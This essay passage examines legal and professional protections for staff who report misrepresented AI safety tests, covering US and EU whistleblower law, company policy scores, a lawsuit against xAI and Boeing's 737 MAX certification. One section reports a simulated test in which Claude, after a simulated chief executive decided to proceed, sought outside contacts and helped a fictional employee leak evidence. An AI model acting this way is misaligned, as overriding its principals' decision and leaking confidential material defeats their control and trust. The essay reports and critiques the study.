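Companies have the most reason to resist the last commitment, because an employee could be wrong about the danger and still reveal a valuable secret. Limiting the commitment to cases where other processes have failed reduces this problem, but someone still has to decide when a process has failed. If an investigation will take two months and the company plans to launch the model next week, the employee may reasonably think the process has already failed.

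OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also pointed to an anonymous hotline that had been available to staff since that April. Five signatories still worked at the two companies. Four of them, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, which suggests that some staff still expected trouble.

By 1 July, whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The Associated Press reported that they wanted the agency to investigate whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements illegally discouraged staff from raising concerns with regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office shared their letter, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately comment, and neither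 has announced an outcome.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, saying it had "long had" the policy. It forbids retaliation and confirms that employees can report to government agencies. According to AIWI, Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic said it had been removing these terms and would not enforce existing ones. These changes were voluntary, and the law that had allowed such broad agreements stayed the same.

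### What the law protects

Legislators have since given some AI staff specific protection, but it depends on where they work, what their job is and what they report.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Main gap for safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Other staff, contractors and smaller harms |
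| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected breach of any law | Dangers that break no law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Staff employed outside the EU |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders, among other offences | Results that don't matter to investors |

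California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, not proof of it. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and, as the Future of Life Institute notes, send monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must show the reports to their directors and officers, except anyone accused in a report. Illinois' SB 315 has similar rules on retaliation and anonymous reporting.

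An employee who sues under SB 53 only has to show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and award legal fees. The act offers no reward for reporting and doesn't protect employees who go to journalists.

SB 53 would probably protect a tester who reported that the published figure of 18 should have been 22, provided the break-ins were relevant to a catastrophic risk. The act bans false statements about such risks, so the tester would be reporting a violation. An engineer outside the safety team who saw the same discrepancy might not be a covered employee, but could rely on section 1102.5 because the false statement breaks a law.

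A tester who complains only that the evaluation was too short is in a weaker position. The company may have broken no rule, so the tester has to argue that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, but a rushed test leaves people unsure whether one exists. Legal protection is stronger when there is better evidence of danger, so someone who reports that the company failed to look for that evidence may get the least protection.

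In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects workers who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report to an authority without first telling their employer. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Workers can also go public in some cases, for instance if the authority fails to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that it did so for another reason.

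The directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. This could help a tester who thinks managers have reinterpreted a threshold to avoid the safeguards it was meant to require. But the directive takes effect through national laws, so a tester employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it to challenge a dismissal there, even after reporting a breach in Europe.

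British law, which covers staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, comes closer to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. It can protect a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

The rules for American listed companies offer whistleblowers money, which the AI laws do not. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. For an award to match the $2 million that Kokotajlo expected to lose, the SEC would need to collect between about $7 million and $20 million. The award would also come only after a successful case, whereas a whistleblower who is fired loses income immediately.

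The SEC paid only $60 million in whistleblower awards in its 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years. Debevoise writes that the agency has also put less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the SEC. The rule also applies to private companies, and the complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on it. Debevoise warns companies that a later administration could still pursue securities fraud committed now. That gives executives a reason to be careful, but it does little to reassure an employee who is deciding now whether to report.

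Securities law also has a narrower purpose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of listed companies to have a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting and auditing. A tester who reported the false 18 would have to explain why it mattered to investors.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap. Senator Grassley introduced it with senators from both parties in May 2025. It would protect AI staff who report in good faith that a developer has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if no other law forbids that failure. It would also make agreements that waive these rights unenforceable, let whistleblowers take their claims to federal court instead of private arbitration, and allow double back pay. However, a tester would still have to show that an inadequate test amounts to a specific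 danger. In mid-2026 AIWI described the bill as still moving through Congress.

### How company policies compare

A company can promise whistleblowers more than the law requires. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows five of the companies' scores out of ten, and its last row covers one of the 29 criteria.

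| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Protection for reporting deception or suppressed safety results | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

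The last row is the most relevant to misreported tests. It covers reports that a company deliberately deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed the results of safety evaluations. OpenAI scored 2 here but received full marks for protecting reports that it had violated its own safety framework. An OpenAI employee who found a false score could therefore report it as a breach of the framework, but it should be obvious to staff that they may report a lie about a safety test.

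Anthropic's policy covers AI concerns well but is weaker on what happens after a report. It got full marks for anonymous two-way communication, which lets an investigator ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. This is particularly useful for reports about safety tests, because an investigator may need to ask which run or model version the reporter means. However, Anthropic scored zero both for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and for deadlines to acknowledge reports and give feedback. OpenAI got full marks for the executive channel and both deadlines but zero for anonymous two-way communication.

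Meta told the institute that it was developing a channel for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. All reports would ultimately go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer could therefore receive a complaint about a launch they wanted. Meta could avoid this by sending complaints about senior AI staff directly to its board.

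These scores measure documents better than practice. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so a company may have better procedures than its score suggests. Outsiders can read OpenAI's whistleblowing policy and Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety framework, but the scores for Google DeepMind and Meta are based partly on what those companies said about their private policies. All nine companies scored zero for monitoring whether a whistleblower suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation ends.

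A company with a reasonable whistleblowing policy can still have an intimidating reputation. The institute said that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined its policy scores. An emergency arbitration ruling barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at the company, from promoting her critical memoir or disparaging Meta, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. The book isn't about AI safety tests, but what happened to its author could still intimidate Meta's testers.

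AIWI warned in its preliminary review of OpenAI's policy that the promises against retaliation may not be legally binding, and that the policy didn't clearly separate investigations from the legal department, human resources and executives. OpenAI also gave no assurance that it wouldn't use attorney–client privilege to keep an investigation secret in later litigation. If it did, a tester who reported the change from 22 to 18 and then lost their job might be unable to obtain the findings that confirmed the report.

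### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

The most detailed public claim of retaliation over safety work at an AI developer comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in California state court on 9 June 2026. The account below comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, and no court has tested it.

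Kim alleges that from December 2024 he repeatedly complained that xAI gave too little attention to safety. In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests of whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, could help someone make biological weapons. He moved to the safety team full-time that month, after Grok praised Hitler in public posts. In August he sent the legal department a report which found that the model discriminated against certain racial groups, and he later presented his findings to Elon Musk.

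Kim's supervisor was Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder. According to the complaint, Ba called AI safety "useless" and rejected Kim's proposals, although Musk expected the company to follow the law and test its models properly. Kim gave Musk an update on Friday 12 September 2025 and planned to present his work to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday 15 September, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, allegedly joined the meeting by phone and said there was no basis for the dismissal. Kim alleges that Ba changed his stated reason several times in a later conversation with Hendrycks.

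The complaint also alleges that in about August 2025 Ba misdescribed aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid safety testing required by EU law, and that Musk had to intervene. It doesn't specify what Ba said, to whom, or which test he wanted to avoid. Nor does it say that Kim reported this incident, so even if it happened, it may not be why Kim lost his job.

eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reported that xAI and SpaceX had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also found no formal comment from either company, and added that Ba had left xAI in February 2026. He is not a defendant. Before the suit, xAI had stated that its employees had protections for reporting imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. As of December 2026, no ruling on Kim's claims has become public.

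The timing helps Kim because he lost his job three days after updating Musk, and California law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. But Kim had been complaining for nine months by then, so xAI could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that his complaints were nothing new and that the project had failed. Hendrycks would be an important witness because he heard part of the dismissal. A court may also consider that Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded.

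Kim must also show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a breach of the law. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so he relies on section 1102.5 and other general rules. His lawyers cite a federal ban on spreading information about weapons, a state policy on discrimination by AI, and consumer law. On consumer law, Kim says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased. If the court decides he was only arguing for better engineering, he could lose even if his warnings were correct. SB 53 might not have covered his report on racial bias anyway, because that report didn't concern a catastrophic risk.

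### A simulated disclosure by Claude

AI systems working inside a developer could also notice a false safety result. *'This is AI out of control'* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic tested how one might respond. Researchers made Claude Opus 4.5 an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team, with access to staff messages and research files. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The simulation led it to conflicting results in the safety evaluation of a forthcoming model. It raised them with the team and emailed a simulated version of Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

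The simulated Amodei replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would proceed. Claude wrote that it respected his decision, but then tried to contact outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a fictional junior employee and helped her leak it. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour". Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said the case raised the question of who was accountable for a leak that nobody had told the model to make.

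Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objected that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The objection is fair, since the instructions and the apparent cover-up both pushed the model towards disclosure. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how often Claude would make such a disclosure in a real office. Developers could still use AI systems to compare logs with draft system cards, provided the systems send any discrepancy to a designated human reviewer and cannot contact outsiders.

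### Evidence from other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

Financial incentives seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In American healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The same law might reward an AI tester who exposed a developer for lying about a safety test to win a federal contract. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

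The study also found that 82% of the whistleblowing employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly after speaking up. The researchers could count only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so they couldn't tell how many employees had known about a fraud and stayed silent. Employees may matter even more for exposing misconduct at AI developers, because outsiders see so little there. However, a badly run safety test is harder to recognise as reportable than falsified financial accounts.

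Some evidence supports internal reporting systems. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million internal reports from over 900 listed American companies for *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies where use of these systems was one standard deviation higher later had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. The reports themselves may not have prevented the lawsuits, since better-run companies may simply encourage more reports and also break fewer laws. Still, the findings suggest that managers shouldn't treat a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company.

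AI developers publish too little for anyone to repeat this analysis. In the Future of Life Institute's index, all nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking the outcome of reports and any retaliation. If a developer receives no reports about its safety tests for a year, its testers may have seen no problems or may be afraid to report them. An anonymous staff survey could help show which is true. The institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

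## The assumption that professionals will refuse to misreport

Whistleblowing usually comes after someone has already misreported a test. It would matter much less if testers always refused a manager's request to write 18 instead of 22. Many people expect doctors and accountants to refuse in this way, and they might expect the same of AI evaluators, some of whom took the job because they worry about the dangers. Professional autonomy is the ability of a trained practitioner to follow the standards of the profession against an employer's wishes. Anyone who relies on it to prevent misrepresentation is assuming that:

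1. Testers can tell when a report misleads.
2. They share a standard that puts the public before their employer.
3. They can refuse at a cost they can bear.
4. Their refusal stops the report, rather than passing it to someone else.
5. Their colleagues or a professional body will back them.

If any one of these assumptions is wrong, a false report can get past an honest specialist.

### Recognising a misleading report

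An evaluator who counted 22 successes will know that a reported figure of 18 is false. A specialist may also spot an inaccurate description of the method that a manager would miss, such as a claim that the model had its hacking tools when it didn't. But specialists know most about their own tests, and a report can mislead because of something that happens elsewhere in the company.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, has suggested that developers' published evaluations may not have represented how they actually used their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without some of their usual safeguards in tests during which the models broke into other organisations' systems. Chan inferred this from those incidents and hadn't audited the evaluations. If he is right, an evaluator could write an accurate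 account of a model with its safeguards on, unaware that colleagues were running it without some of them.

Refusing is also harder when the misleading part is a judgement. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) points out that often no single person fully understands an AI system or can predict its behaviour. An evaluator who finds a conclusion too reassuring may therefore be unsure, and a manager can persuade them to accept it without asking anyone to lie.

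### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks four things that help doctors act on their principles. The last column of this table applies his comparison to safety tests.

| | Medicine | AI development | Consequence for a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Doctors have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put their patients' interests first | Staff have no equivalent of a patient and answer to their employer | No client's interests override the launch |
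| Norms | Detailed codes, revised over generations | Short, abstract codes, and staff from many different fields | Colleagues may disagree about what honest reporting requires |
| Methods | Ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents turn principles into practice | No proven equivalents | "Report honestly" doesn't settle how to describe an inconclusive score |
| Accountability | Strong legal and professional penalties | Weak ones | An evaluator can lose a job for refusing, but has no licence to lose for complying |

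Mittelstadt was writing mainly about broad principles such as fairness and human dignity. At least 84 initiatives had published such principles by 2019, and people can sincerely disagree about what they require. But whether a result is 22 or 18 doesn't depend on how anyone interprets fairness. His argument is therefore more relevant to overstated conclusions than to fabricated results, because people can honestly disagree about what counts as "thorough" or "low risk".

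The law has also changed since 2019. An evaluator in California can now tell a manager that publishing the false figure of 18 would probably break SB 53, but the act doesn't give the evaluator a personal duty to the public.

Medicine isn't a perfect model either. Mittelstadt acknowledges that its standards haven't entirely prevented negligence, and that some of the most important ones followed terrible abuses. In the Tuskegee study, doctors at the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The study ran for 40 years, even though the doctors' profession had licences and a long ethical tradition.

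Safety evaluators may have a stronger common purpose than the developers Mittelstadt had in mind, because many of them fear the same catastrophe. But a common purpose doesn't give them a common rule about reporting. One evaluator may refuse to soften a sentence while another softens it to keep some influence, and both could believe they were putting the public first.

### What refusal costs, and whether it works

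*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) argues that staff at AI developers face a social dilemma, a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because they would lose too much by it. If every evaluator refused to misreport, managers would have no reason to ask. But the first to refuse may lose their job while a less scrupulous colleague misreports the result anyway.

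Their evidence for the dilemma comes partly from developers who approached them at conferences and asked whether to risk their jobs over work they thought unethical. This shows that some developers have this worry, but not how common it is.

In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns as software engineers and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Engineers could often identify a problem but lacked the power to solve it, even when relatively senior. Company incentives worked against them, and some couldn't risk their income or immigration status.

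For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for anything that didn't help a launch. Their companies rewarded measurable results, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. As a result, they took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

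Neither study focused on people who test models for catastrophic risks, and neither can show how often staff give in to pressure. People with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview. Safety evaluators have some advantages over Ali's interviewees, because they produce numbers and the company's framework requires their work. But they face the same kinds of launches and reorganisations. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, which no court has ruled on, alleges that even direct access to Elon Musk didn't protect a safety engineer's job.

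A refusal may achieve little if the company can find someone else willing to misreport. Suppose a manager wants the false 18 reported and keeps asking qualified people until one agrees. The table shows the chance that the manager succeeds if each person decides independently.

| People the manager can ask | If each has a 90% chance of refusing | If each has a 99% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
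| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |

A team in which nine people out of ten are honest can therefore still produce a false report fairly easily. The table overstates the risk in one respect, because everyone who refuses becomes a witness who could report the manager. But the manager may also know whom to ask first, or may change the figure without asking anyone, and the table understates the risk in those cases.

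Refusal is more effective when a report can't go ahead without the agreement of the person refusing. As OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati could send a model for review despite what she says Sam Altman had told her. A junior evaluator who doubted the same claim would have had to persuade someone with her authority.

### Boeing's authorised representatives

Boeing's 737 MAX is a stricter test of professional judgement, because some of the company's engineers had a formal duty to a regulator as well as to their employer. Two of the airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know the software existed.

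*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how this design won approval. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has let manufacturers' employees do some of its work for more than 50 years. Boeing paid its authorised representatives, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked a design against the rules. The FAA intended to delegate low-risk or well-understood designs and to examine new and critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

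That same month, Boeing surveyed the staff who did this work, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure. In their comments, staff blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their roles as Boeing experts and as FAA representatives.

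A person can feel pressure without giving in to it, so the survey doesn't show that anyone approved an unsafe design. But the committee also documented four cases in which representatives kept important information from the FAA, or at least left no sign of having passed it on:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test.
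- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed.
- In 2016 a representative asked colleagues how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what faulty sensor data would do to it. Boeing didn't properly address either concern, and both problems later contributed to the crashes.
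- In 2017 and 2018 a representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which an alert about conflicting sensor readings did not work.

In the third case, the representative recognised the danger two years before the first crash and raised it with colleagues, as most companies would want, but didn't report it to the regulator. The committee acknowledged that in several cases nothing required the representatives to report what they knew to the FAA. Pressure may explain why some didn't, but a representative could also have thought that raising the matter inside Boeing was enough.

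Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of the staff surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure. He said that competitive pressure "never, never takes priority over safety". John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, said that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response to the survey and agreed with it. In reply to the committee's report, the FAA said that its processes had consistently produced safe designs but that it welcomed the scrutiny, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

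The committee concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight and that representatives couldn't act independently of Boeing. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, so a representative who went to the FAA might not have found support. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on the representatives.

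Federal prosecutors went further than the committee on deception. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, with fraud. He was the only individual to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, was not an authorised representative, but his experience shows what could happen to a manager who spoke up. In June 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff were skipping procedures, and recommended that Boeing temporarily stop the production line. By Pierson's account, he told the programme head five weeks later that the military would stop in such conditions, and the programme head replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Pierson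 retired early in August, and Boeing kept increasing production. Muilenburg said that Boeing had looked into the concerns and added quality checks. Pierson's warning was reasonable, but the committee found no evidence that the production problems caused either crash.

AI evaluators are in a weaker formal position than Boeing's representatives were. They don't act for a regulator, and their employer usually controls the whole test, whereas Boeing controlled 87% of the tasks. For professional judgement to work better at AI developers than it did at Boeing, staff will need something else to strengthen their position.

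### The bargaining power of AI researchers

Staff at AI developers may be better placed than other professionals to refuse to misreport. Few people can train or test the most advanced models, rival companies compete to hire them, and many are rich. Someone with $5 million in the bank and three job offers can refuse an order more easily than an aircraft engineer with a mortgage and one large employer nearby. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by November 2026. A listing makes it easier for staff to sell shares they already own, once any limits on selling have ended.

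Some researchers have used this freedom. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language report on an Axios article, states that at least ten people, including several senior managers, had left leading AI companies over serious concerns about the technology. Others have criticised the industry openly. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI about how fast the race could safely go. Some researchers also organised that year around an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

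Collective action has changed a company's plans before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. Mittelstadt calls such protests some cause for hope. But Palantir reportedly took over the work, as Strümke and colleagues would predict when one group refuses work that another is willing to do.

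Axios reported broader staff warnings on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen sources described worries about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, including about tests in which a model had become difficult or even impossible to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders thought the problems could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, to strengthen security.

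These accounts show that many insiders will tell a journalist about a general danger, but they are weaker evidence that the same people would refuse to sign a particular safety report. The press accounts don't name the employees who feared for safety, and they don't report that any of them alleged a company had falsified a test. An employee who objects to a false score has to contradict a named manager, often in a team too small for anonymity.

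A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes an honest person from the next test. If the people most willing to refuse to misreport are also the most willing to leave, the remaining staff become easier to pressure. A resignation helps most when the departing employee can explain what was wrong, which confidentiality agreements often prevent.

The 2023 letter that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI is the clearest example of how much power AI staff have when they act together. But they used that power to support an executive the directors no longer trusted, rather than to defend a safety process.

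The signatories may have cared about safety and still signed, because the directors had explained little and the company seemed close to collapse. But they also had a financial reason to sign, since a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was at risk. Signing was safe because nearly everyone else signed too. An evaluator who refuses to report 18 has none of these advantages, and succeeding might reduce the value of colleagues' shares. So although the letter is good evidence that staff have power, it is poor evidence that they would use it to support a lone objector.

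A junior evaluator also has much less individual power than a famous researcher. Suppose the evaluator joined eight months ago and will receive no shares until the end of the first year. Refusing to misreport results now could mean losing the job and the whole first grant of shares, and few people outside the company would notice the departure. An evaluator on a work visa may also have to leave the country. Government institutes and non-profits hire people with these skills, so the evaluator may find another job, though probably at lower pay.

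Junior evaluators have more power if they refuse together shortly before a launch. If five refuse, a company that has allowed one week for testing can't recruit and train replacements in time. It would have to delay the launch, release the model without the promised test, or ask less qualified staff to finish the work. Each option would leave evidence for an auditor. But the five would first have to discover that they shared doubts, which is hard if each sees only part of the test or fears that a colleague will tell the manager.

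### Licensing, codes and written dissent

Strümke and colleagues want to remove the social dilemma by turning AI development into a licensed profession like medicine. Everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems would need a licence, which they could lose for breaking a binding code. National organisations would maintain the code and keep registers of members. An employer would gain little by replacing someone who refused, because the replacement would have to follow the same code. This would move the company from the middle column of the table above towards the right-hand one.

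This works only if the licence changes behaviour, and a code of ethics may not do so by itself. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a study in which 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios. Telling some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, made no observable difference to their answers. The scenarios were hypothetical and nobody could lose a licence, so the study is a fair test of a voluntary code but not of a binding one.

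Licensed professionals can also fail to report each other's misconduct, even though they answer to a code and a regulator and could lose their licences. In 2022 the accounting firm Ernst & Young admitted that 49 of its audit staff had sent or received answer keys to the ethics exams for accounting licences. The SEC fined the firm $100 million and found that a significant number of other staff had known about cheating and not reported it.

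There are practical objections too. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say who counts as an AI developer, that rival bodies could publish conflicting codes, and that large companies could influence the codes they support. Licensing could also slow down a field whose tests change every few months, and a company could move the work to a country that requires no licence.

A narrower licence would avoid some of these problems. A government could require a licensed evaluator to sign each test result used to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, instead of licensing everyone who builds AI. That would cover far fewer people, and a manager couldn't publish the false 18 without finding an evaluator willing to risk their career. The supply of evaluators would probably shrink, which would make testing slower and more expensive but each evaluator harder to replace.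 The licensing body would have to treat an honest mistake differently from a lie, or evaluators might hide their errors to protect their licences.

A protected right of written dissent would be quicker to introduce, because it doesn't require agreement on who belongs to the profession. Barkett and colleagues observe that in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels and others overruled them through the proper processes. They propose that companies record safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and pass them up a chain separate from the managers under pressure to launch.

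At Boeing, such a rule could have sent the representative's questions about MCAS to the FAA without the representative having to decide whether to bypass a colleague. At an AI developer, it would help most with rushed or badly designed tests, which whistleblower laws cover poorly. If a tester wrote that one week was too short, someone with authority over the launch would have to answer.

Managers could reasonably object that a stubborn employee might use this right to delay every release. A company could reduce the risk by giving managers a short deadline to answer each objection, then letting the launch proceed even if the tester still objects, with the objection attached to the report. Managers might also answer every objection with the same empty paragraph, so an auditor should read a sample of the answers.

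Protecting dissenters from retaliation is hard. In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers at makers of large airliners to interfere with employees who act for the FAA. Boeing also reorganised the unit where these employees work. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the same law found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still punish these employees through their salaries and the order of temporary lay-offs. An AI developer that wants honest objections should therefore not let anyone responsible for the launch make decisions about a dissenting evaluator's pay or job.
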